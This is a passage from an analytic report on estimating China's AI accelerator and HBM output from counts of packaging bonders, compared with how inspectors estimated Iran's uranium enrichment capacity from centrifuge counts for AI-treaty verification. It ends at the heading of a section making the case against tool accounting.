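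The shape of the distribution matters most for the largest source of error, bonder speed. OIML cautions that the standard formula may fail when a dominant factor does not follow a bell curve. Bonder speed might not, because it depends on whether the bonder finishes each joint or only tacks it for the oven. If the two methods were equally likely and tacking doubled the speed, the example's median would rise to 3.9 million, with a band of 1.8 to 8.5 million. An inspector could check for ovens in an afternoon, and finding them would return the error to ×/÷ 1.73, with a median of 5.5 million.

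### The lowest of several uncertain ceilings

In each trial, the inspector calculates the ceilings set by memory, interposers, substrates and logic dies, and keeps the lowest. The inspector then sorts the results from all the trials. Packaging yield appears in every ceiling, so the inspector should draw it once per trial and use that value for all four.

This procedure gives a lower median than taking the lowest of the four medians. If memory and interposers each have a median ceiling of 2.77 million and their errors are independent, each ceiling has an even chance of exceeding that figure, so both exceed it in only a quarter of trials. In the other three-quarters, at least one limits output to less than 2.77 million.

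| Independent ceilings, each 2.77 million ×/÷ 1.73 | Median of the lowest | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8 million | 1.6–4.8 million |
| Two | 2.3 million | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Three | 2.1 million | 1.4–3.1 million |

The effect is largest in a country that has matched its memory, packaging and substrate capacity to one another, as a sensible planner would. A limit far above the others makes little difference. If converted civilian lines could supply substrates for 6.8 million accelerators, with a band of ×/÷ 1.5, substrates would limit output more than the example's memory supply in only about 1.5% of trials.

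The formula for combining bands works poorly here because it requires a result that changes smoothly with its inputs, and the lowest of several ceilings has a kink wherever one ceiling drops below another. Under OIML's conditions, sampling requires only that the result have no sudden jumps.

### Adding a second estimate

Inspectors can narrow the band by estimating the same output in another way. Suppose records of the large substrates used by the packaging plant suggest 2.2 million accelerators, with a band of ×/÷ 1.5. The best combination is an average of the logarithms, with each estimate weighted by 1 ÷ b²:

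- **Bonder estimate:** 2.77 million, *b* = 0.546, weight 3.35, or 36% of the total.
- **Substrate estimate:** 2.2 million, *b* = 0.405, weight 6.08, or 64% of the total.

The combined estimate is 2.39 million. Its *b* is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.326, so the band is ×/÷ 1.38. Output should be between 1.7 and 3.3 million, a narrower range than either estimate gives alone.

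Combining the two estimates does not shrink errors they share. If both relied on the same guess about the accelerator's design, and that guess added an error of ×/÷ 1.3, the combined band would be ×/÷ 1.52. Adding more estimates based on the same guess could not bring the band below ×/÷ 1.3.

An upper limit is much less informative than a second estimate, because it is no evidence that output came close to the limit. If inspectors were certain that the country had interposers for no more than 3.5 million accelerators, they would cap every trial at that figure. The top of the band would drop from 4.8 to 3.5 million, but the median would stay at 2.77 million and the bottom at 1.6 million.

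Averaging can also hide a serious disagreement. If the substrate estimate were 8 million instead of 2.2 million, the weighted average would be 5.5 million ×/÷ 1.38, a range that excludes both of the estimates being averaged. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particles, weights results by their errors and can multiply the combined error by a scale factor when the results disagree, according to a post on the science blog Science 2.0. Here the scale factor would be 2.6, and the range would widen to 2.4 to 12.7 million.

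That range reflects the uncertainty but is of little use to an inspector. When two physics results conflicted by far more than their stated errors, the blog's author thought that at least one team had probably badly underestimated a systematic error. Inspectors should look for a similar mistake before averaging the two figures. They should also consider that both figures might be right, because the extra substrates might have gone to accelerators whose memory came from bonders the inspectors had not seen.

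### Bias

Averaging reduces random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next, but it doesn't reduce a bias, which shifts every measurement the same way. If operators slowed all their bonders by 20% whenever inspectors visited, the inspectors would measure about 480 bonds an hour instead of the true 600. Timing more machines would narrow the error band around 480 until it excluded the true figure.

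A known bias needs a correction. For example, Kulicke & Soffa's brochure speed was 2.0 to 2.8 times what its machine achieved in film-based processes. An inspector with only a brochure for a similar machine could divide its speed by 2.4 and add a band of at least ×/÷ 1.2 for uncertainty in that correction. Keeping the brochure speed and using a very wide band instead would leave the median far too high.

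Bias is harder to recognize when no one knows the true value. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's shipments of 3-nanometer wafers were higher than SemiAnalysis' in every quarter of 2025, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. Four random differences would all fall on the same side about one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence of bias. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price of $20,000 a wafer and suggests that the true price may have been higher in some quarters. Its total for the year is 8% higher than SemiAnalysis', and a price of about $21,600, which is within Epoch AI's own range, would close that gap.

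### Machines that nobody counted

The example's band of ×/÷ 1.1 on the number of bonders allows for counting mistakes in known buildings, such as including a spare machine or one that assembles processors. It does not allow for a factory that inspectors don't know about, and running more trials in the spreadsheet doesn't help, because every trial gives that factory zero bonders.

Published models have similar gaps. Epoch AI does not model Google's and Amazon's inventories, and says this probably understates their use of components, especially HBM. Its sales model sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data center chip, to zero, so any L40 revenue leads it to overstate sales of other Nvidia chips.

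An independent figure for total supply can reveal buyers missing from a count. Epoch AI used memory makers' revenues to get a total for the world's HBM, and found that the four US designers accounted for only 64% of it by value in the last quarter of 2024. That left about $2.65 billion unexplained. The unexplained amount fell to $940 million the next quarter, and Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to Chinese stockpiling ahead of US export controls. A secret factory that made its own memory would appear in neither the total nor the list of buyers.

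Inspectors could try to include a hidden factory in the sampling by giving it a probability. If they thought there was a 10% chance of one with 50 bonders like those in the example, the median would rise from 2.8 to 2.9 million and the top of the band from 4.8 to 5.2 million. The result would barely change, although the factory, if it existed, would support 1.4 million accelerators a year. The 10% would also be a guess, and counting declared machines could not improve it.

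Koopmanschap and Barten similarly separate checks on known AI chips in use from the search for hidden facilities, and they expect the search to fail first as facilities get smaller. Inspectors of chip factories should likewise report separately the band for the bonders they have counted and whatever they know about possible hidden ones.

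## How published estimates of Chinese output have compared

Analysts have had to estimate China's output without seeing any bonders, whereas inspectors would see at least the declared ones. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of the analysts' forecasts.

Chinese HBM makers publish little that helps outsiders estimate their output. CXMT filed for a stock listing in December 2025, but Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, found that its prospectus does not mention HBM. The filings show that ordinary memory brought in roughly 99% of the company's $8.6 billion revenue in 2025, so HBM earned at most about $86 million. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, that is equivalent to about 360,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes.

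The estimates compared here start from DRAM wafers, imports or company revenues, not from a count of bonders. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* comes closest to a tool-based figure. It reports that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, bought equipment for about 3,000 HBM wafers a month. XMC's project uses hybrid bonding, so a count of thermocompression bonders would miss that line.

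### CXMT's memory output in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast two million CXMT stacks for 2026. Erich Grunewald's median estimate was 7 million, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 18.6 million. If his distribution is lognormal, his 90% range is 1.9 to 25 million, a factor of 3.6 on either side of the median. The SemiAnalysis forecast is just inside that range.

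A later Epoch AI model estimates the number of accelerators instead of HBM stacks. Its median is 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC. With four stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks to make them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT's total output would then be about 1.4 million stacks, one fifth of Grunewald's median.

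All such estimates depend on the same conversion:

**good stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ stack height**

Wang and colleagues supply most of the inputs. They estimate that CXMT assigned about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would assign nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. They assume that, for 8-high HBM3, 35% of the DRAM dies work and 70% of the stacks survive stacking and packaging. Each wafer then yields about 18 good stacks, assuming 600 dies per wafer, as earlier for SK Hynix.

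The remaining choice is which wafers to count toward 2026. The table assumes steady growth during the year and 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025.

| What the estimate counts | Wafers | Good stacks |
|---|---|---|
| The year-end rate, multiplied by 12 | 360,000 | 6.6 million |
| Wafers started in 2026 | 210,000 | 3.9 million |
| Stacks finished in 2026, three months after the wafers start | 144,000 | 2.7 million |
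| Stacks in accelerators finished in 2026, five months after the wafers start | 111,000 | 2.0 million |

Changing only the timing assumptions changes the estimate by a factor of more than three. The first row is close to Grunewald's median and the last matches the forecast by Patel and colleagues, but this could be a coincidence. Patel and colleagues made their forecast nine months before these wafer figures came out, and Grunewald could have reached 7 million from other inputs, such as 210,000 wafers and an overall yield of 44%. Epoch AI reports that, in its own model, treating the wafer figures as year-end rates and adding a five-month delay cut Huawei's output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. Without those two adjustments, the model would imply 5.6 million CXMT stacks.

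Yield matters less than timing but is still important. Raising the overall yield from 25% to 40% would increase every row by about 60%.

The number of wafers CXMT will assign to HBM is hard to forecast because the decision is partly political. Wang and colleagues expect the company to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 30,000 HBM wafers a month would be less than 9% of the total. Ordinary DRAM earns higher margins and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer, so CXMT has a commercial reason to keep the HBM share low. The Chinese government wants domestic AI chips and could press the company to raise it. Moving another tenth of CXMT's capacity to HBM would more than double its HBM wafers, if it had the tools to process them.

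A bonder count would have done little to settle the disagreement. Making two million good 8-high stacks in a year, at a stacking yield of 70%, requires 23 million bonds and seven or eight bonders like those in the example. Making seven million requires about 25 bonders. If inspectors had found 50 bonders at CXMT, all the published estimates would have remained possible.

CXMT may well have bought more bonders than it needs. Zakaria wrote in late 2025 that export controls did not restrict the bonding equipment used for HBM, although two months earlier Patel and colleagues had listed Hanmi's HBM3 bonders as restricted.

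### What CXMT had achieved by late 2026

The evidence so far favors the lower estimates. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues believed the company was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 steadily and might skip that generation for HBM3E. By late August, CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

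By the end of October, CXMT had sent HBM samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Popa cites a source who said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. According to Downing, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume a month later.

A company in that position was not going to finish seven million stacks by December 31. Even the 1.4 million implied by Epoch AI's model looks high, since most of those stacks would have had to reach a packaging plant by early November. Grunewald gave a 90% chance of more than 2.5 million, and the true figure is probably below that. An 80% range should miss one time in five, so one miss does not show that his was badly set.

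Some production may also have escaped notice. Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. If a Chinese factory makes that memory, outsiders have not established which one or how much it produces.

### Huawei's accelerators in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four. A US official put it at about 200,000 Ascend chips, while Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

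The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The three higher figures agree to within 2%, although Patel and colleagues count units shipped, Epoch AI counts units produced and IDC counts shipments within China. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between those two is weaker support than IDC's count.

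The figure of 200,000 was clearly too low as a total for Huawei's shipments. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026) cites IDC figures that put Huawei's shipments above 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone.

The official may have meant only what China's own factories could make. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. By their count, Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs, with two logic dies each, and about 152,000 910Bs, with one each, in 2025. Those chips contain 1.46 million dies, so Huawei needed about 1.8 million if 20% were lost in packaging. The TSMC dies could have covered the entire year, so domestic production might have been small even though shipments were large.

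Patel and colleagues would reject that defense of the figure. They argue that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Whichever meaning the official intended, domestic production and total shipments differed in 2025, and a count of tools in Chinese factories measures only domestic production.

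A count based on logic dies would have erred in the opposite direction. Patel and colleagues calculate that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million accelerators from the available dies in 2025, which is 46% more than it shipped.

### The accelerators without HBM

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them Ascend 950PRs, the model that appears to use no HBM.

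The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes a prompt before generating an answer. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, so slow memory reduces performance less than it does during generation. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the older 910C, but half the bandwidth. Huawei can therefore reserve its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same logic design and handles generation.

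Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably LPDDR, the kind found in phones and laptops, because of that low bandwidth and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But it allows that CXMT may have designed a custom product that is partly like HBM. If that product consists of bonded stacks, some of the 750,000 accelerators would depend on bonders. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

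A count of domestic HBM bonders looks somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. The table uses Epoch AI's median for each chip type and the chip's published bandwidth.

| Accelerators | Number | Share of units | Share of total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, without HBM | 750,000 | 50% | 31% |
| 910C, with stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 29% | 36% |
| 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 25% |
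| 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 8% |

Even by this measure, domestic bonders would account for only a quarter of the total.

Patel and colleagues forecast that domestic HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Their forecast of total output was wrong because they dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. They therefore expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM.

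Huawei's shipments rose in the first half of 2026. IDC counted 572,000 of its accelerators, according to 凤凰网, already 70% of the previous year's total. Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market and Nvidia had 34%, as TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also reports. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. An increase of that size is possible, since IDC's figures for 2025 show a second-half increase of up to 70%.

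DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei accounting for more than half. That implies at least 1.06 million for Huawei, slightly less than it would ship if its second half matched its first. Full-year figures were not yet available in early December, but shipments would have to drop by more than half in six months for the year's total to fall below the 2025 level.

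Half-year shipments do not show which memory Huawei used. If second-half shipments fall short, late deliveries of the 950DT would be a likely cause, because Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter and it needs the HBM that CXMT has been slow to make.

### The 13 million stacks

Most of the HBM in Huawei's accelerators came from abroad before export controls ended legal sales to China. The US Commerce Department announced those controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. The government and the press had signaled for months that they were coming. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks in China's stockpile, according to Patel and colleagues. It had largely failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell.

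Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses. A factory outside China would need about 36 bonders like the example's to make 13 million 8-high stacks in a year at 99% yield per layer.

Outsiders have trouble telling how much of the stockpile remains. Epoch AI estimates it by subtraction:

1. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
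2. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80%, these used 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

The result is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the result would fall by almost half, to 150,000 accelerators, and if it received 90%, the result would rise by almost half, to 410,000.

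Smuggled memory complicates the subtraction further. Epoch AI assumes that some of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 in 2026 and brings that year's total to 430,000. It estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, by treating sales above their normal level as smuggled memory and dividing by $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

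Analysts disagree about whether this flow of HBM into China continues. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it and the distributors' revenues returned to normal. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues still described routes through third countries. Some intermediaries ship HBM in partly assembled modules that do not count as finished chips. Firms in China then remove the memory and package it with their own logic dies.

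### Smuggled accelerators

China also obtains finished accelerators made abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At an 80% packaging yield, the 13 million stacks in the memory stockpile could support 1.3 million 910Cs, or about one million H100-equivalents, which is more than the 660,000 estimated to have been smuggled.

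Epoch AI estimated the smuggling figure in two ways. The first method adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, and gives 700,000.

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%. With 300,000 known H100-equivalents, the total would be 3 million at a 10% detection rate and 375,000 at 80%, before any correction for false allegations.

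Each method alone is uncertain by a factor of about 3 in either direction, and averaging random draws from the two reduces that factor to about 2.3. The reduction is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and several smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence.

Other estimates share some of the same material, so they provide less confirmation than they appear to. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used parts of the Center's model for its own count of dealers. If the Center misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect all three.

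The range for smuggled accelerators is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Even an exact count of Huawei's output would therefore leave China's total computing power highly uncertain.

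## What centrifuge counts taught inspectors about estimating output

Iran's nuclear program is the closest precedent for estimating accelerator output from counts of bonders. Governments used counts of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to estimate how soon it could make the material for a bomb. Those counts came from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who spent years inside the enrichment plants and also measured the uranium that went in and came out. The analysts who estimated Huawei's output never got inside its factories.

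### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?* puts the minimum for a nuclear explosive at 20% uranium-235 and the ideal at over 90%. A centrifuge holds uranium gas in a fast-spinning cylinder. The heavier isotope drifts toward the wall, so the gas near the center becomes richer in uranium-235. One machine barely changes the mixture, so plants link many into a cascade. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) describes Iran's basic cascade as 164 machines in 15 stages.

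A cascade divides its feed into enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails. The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much sorting this takes:

**SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. An operator with uranium to spare can leave more uranium-235 in the tails and do less separative work. Glaser analyzes a Pakistani plant design that leaves 0.4%, which takes 280 kilograms of feed but only 165 SWU.

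The IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth of material is the significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of uranium, which takes 4,600 to 5,400 SWU to produce by the figures above. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet written during negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal.

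### One year under the 2015 deal

Breakout time is how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one nuclear weapon. Starting from natural uranium, it is:

**breakout time in years = 5,000 ÷ (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)**

The deal allowed Iran to operate 5,060 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuges. At 1 SWU a year each, they would take 5,000 ÷ 5,060 = 0.99 years to produce 5,000 SWU. Heinonen and Henderson reported that Washington wanted a breakout time of at least one year, up from two or three months. Negotiators could use the formula to turn that goal into a number of machines that inspectors could count.

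The result depends heavily on what Iran feeds into the centrifuges. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that most of the enrichment work goes into reaching the first few percent.

| Starting material | SWU for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 | 12 months |
| Uranium at 3.5% | 1,500 | 3.5 months |
| Uranium at 60% | About 60 | Less than a week |

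The middle row uses Glaser's figure of 54 SWU per kilogram. The last row assumes the tails contain 20% uranium-235. None of the times include preparing the machines.

A limit on centrifuges would therefore have achieved little without a limit on enriched uranium. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of material at 3.67%, less than a third of what it would need for one weapon. *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter article from Strategic Simplicity, works through what would happen from there if Iran started with 5,000 SWU of annual capacity and added two cascades a month. By the end of the seventh month, it would have 1,000 kilograms at 3.67%, and it would need almost two more months to produce enough 90% uranium for a weapon. Rearranging the cascades would bring the total closer to a year.

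### Why the estimates differed

Experts agreed on the formula but disagreed about what to put into it. The output of each machine was the easiest term to get badly wrong. Glaser calculates 2.5 SWU a year for a centrifuge of the IR-1's type, but Heinonen reported that Iran's machines had averaged only 0.75 to 1. The deal's 5,060 machines would have had a breakout time of less than five months at 2.5 SWU and almost 16 months at 0.75. The gap between a bonder's brochure speed and its speed in a real process is about as large.

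Different assumptions can also produce the same answer. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that Iran would need 126,500 IR-1s to do 100,000 SWU a year, or 0.79 SWU each. It treats 100,000 SWU as enough for 25 bombs, or 4,000 SWU each. Heinonen assumed a more productive machine and a larger bomb. Both estimated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in 2015 would take between six and seven months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, so their agreement is weak evidence for either set of assumptions.

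Analysts disagreed even about how much uranium a bomb needs. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Estimates of Iran’s Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* uses 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, whereas the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in it. At 90% enrichment, the institute's figure is 10% lower. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* adds that a weapon can use somewhat less than a significant quantity if its designers use large amounts of explosive to compress the uranium.

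Output also depended on how Iran arranged its cascades. It could leave them as they were and pass the uranium through several times, or it could spend time connecting them into a more efficient chain. For 6,000 machines starting from natural uranium, Glaser estimates that repeated passes would yield 38 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, and the connected chain would yield 91. Producing one significant quantity would take almost nine months with repeated passes and less than four with the connected chain. Glaser thinks connecting the cascades would be worthwhile even if the changes took several months. With a large stock of 3.5% uranium, however, repeated passes are slightly faster, so Iran could leave the cascades as they were.

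Breakage probably mattered less. If a tenth of the machines failed over the year and Iran replaced none, the average number running would be about 5% lower, which would add less than three weeks to a one-year breakout. Spare machines would eliminate most of that delay.

Analysts also had to decide how many technical difficulties to assume in Iran's program. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* warns against assigning arbitrary ones, since the program could do better than expected as well as worse. The institute therefore estimates realistic minimum breakout times. These suit a government deciding how quickly it must react, but they are poor forecasts of what a country will do. Similarly, an inspector who assumes that bonders run at their surge rate is estimating the most a plant could realistically produce, which is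 a poor forecast of its actual output.

Estimates differed more when the centrifuges changed. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) estimated that a revived deal would give a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months, compared with the 12 months that the Obama administration had claimed for the original. Misztal and Ruhe wrote for an advocacy institute, but a shorter breakout time is plausible because Iran had much better centrifuges by then.

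### Counting parts, spares and ore

Counting the machines in known plants cannot rule out a secret plant. Heinonen described how Iran could enrich uranium to a low level at a declared plant and finish enriching it at a smaller hidden site. He wanted inspectors to establish how many centrifuges the country had and where each one was.

The deal also covered centrifuge rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (flexible joints between sections of the rotor). Iran had to give inspectors an inventory of both, and for 20 years inspectors could count and number them, including those in new machines. If the inventory was complete, Iran could not build a secret plant from declared parts without some going missing from the count.

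Iran also had to put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could take them out only to replace broken ones. It had about 19,000 installed before the deal and could keep 6,104 IR-1s in place, so it had to remove nearly 13,000. For 25 years, inspectors could also track the uranium concentrate that Iran produced from its ore until it reached the plant that converts it into other compounds. A secret plant would need six to eight tonnes of natural uranium to make one significant quantity.

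A count of installed bonders would leave the same gaps that these measures cover. Spare bonders correspond to the stored centrifuges, and bond heads to the rotor tubes. DRAM wafers are the nearest equivalent to ore, but they are much harder to track. If 80% of DRAM dies work and the other yields match the example's, 100,000 accelerators would take about 24,000 wafers, which is only 0.6% of a year's output at the rate analysts expect CXMT to reach by the end of 2026.

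### What inspectors lost in 2021

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended much of the monitoring in February 2021. Inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and those where it assembles and tests the machines. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to more sites and information. It no longer notified the agency of new nuclear facilities at the time it decided to build them.

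Inspectors lost their monitoring of centrifuges, but they continued to visit the declared enrichment plants and could still follow the uranium there. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on whether Iran still makes centrifuges.

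By then, the number of machines had also become a poor guide to breakout time. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow as many as ten bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security had already judged in September 2022 that Iran's breakout time "remains at zero" (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*).

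### Since the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That estimate covers known sites. Inspectors had not seen the workshops for more than four years, so they had no reliable total to subtract the 22,000 from and could not calculate how many machines Iran had left.

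They have since lost track of the uranium as well. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month. Satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access in February 2026 but did not get it. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran until early June, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

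Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential report from November 13.

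FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency's board voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such action in 20 years. FDD, a Washington think tank, did not expect China or Russia to support new penalties there. The referral has not restored inspectors' access. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the board in November that the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr.

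### Centrifuges and bonders compared

| | Centrifuges in Iran | Bonders |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine makes | Enriched uranium | Memory stacks, or packages of many kinds of chip |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed number |
| Civilian uses | Reactor fuel and some medical and industrial isotopes | Most of the computing industry's high-end memory and packaging |
| Balance of materials | Uranium in must equal uranium out, for each isotope | Dies in must equal stacks, scrap and inventory |
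| Physical traces | Uranium particles in samples from the site | Ordinary silicon and solder |
| Change in the product | Weapon-grade uranium stays the same | New memory and accelerator designs every year or two |
| Who makes the machine | Iran's own workshops | A handful of commercial toolmakers |

The inspectors' best safeguard was checking the balance of materials. A centrifuge cannot create uranium-235, so the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the product and the tails. An operator who secretly made richer uranium at a declared plant would have to explain either missing feed or tails with too little uranium-235. Inspectors could notice the discrepancy without knowing how fast the machines ran.

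A bonder line also has a material balance, since every die ends up in a good stack, in scrap or in storage. Dies are easier to count than gas is to measure. But no physical law determines how many stacks should fail, so a factory can hide good stacks by underreporting its yield.

If an AI agreement copied the one-year goal of the Iran deal, the permitted number of bonders would depend on the threshold the parties chose. A threshold of a million accelerators would allow about 36 of the example's bonders, while a threshold of 10,000 would allow none.

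The significant quantity was partly a convention. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* argues that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single untested weapon, and that breakout time leaves out the work of building the bomb. Still, the shared figure gave everyone the same starting point. Memory stacks are likewise not finished accelerators, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to negotiate their equivalent of the significant quantity from scratch.

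Centrifuges have several uses. Iran planned to use some of them at its Fordow plant to make isotopes for medicine and industry, and Heinonen warned that machines used for xenon could be switched back to uranium fairly easily. More importantly, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, fueling the reactor at Bushehr would take 25 times as many IR-1s as the deal let Iran operate. Iran could accept such a small program because Russia supplied the fuel. A country with a large memory industry would be much less willing to give up 96% of its bonders.

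### The case for tool accounting

Iran's case shows that a crude estimate can be good enough to build an agreement on. The formula had two main terms, and analysts outside government could check it. They broadly confirmed the official figure of about a year, even though the machine's design rating was more than twice its real output. Operating experience at declared plants had narrowed the range for real output to 0.75 to 1 SWU, a factor of 1.3. Inspectors could likewise measure bonder output on declared lines, which would greatly reduce the largest source of error in the bonder estimate.

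Bonders may be easier to track than centrifuges. Iran made its own centrifuges in workshops that it could close to inspectors, whereas most bonders come from a few toolmakers outside China that keep sales records. This advantage would shrink if China learned to make good bonders.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used system of nuclear safeguards, which includes the Additional Protocol. Governments strengthened earlier, weaker systems after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can expand quickly. Such a system could include inspections of chip factories to measure production, which are among the ten possible methods listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil,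 Reed and colleagues, 2024).

### The case against it

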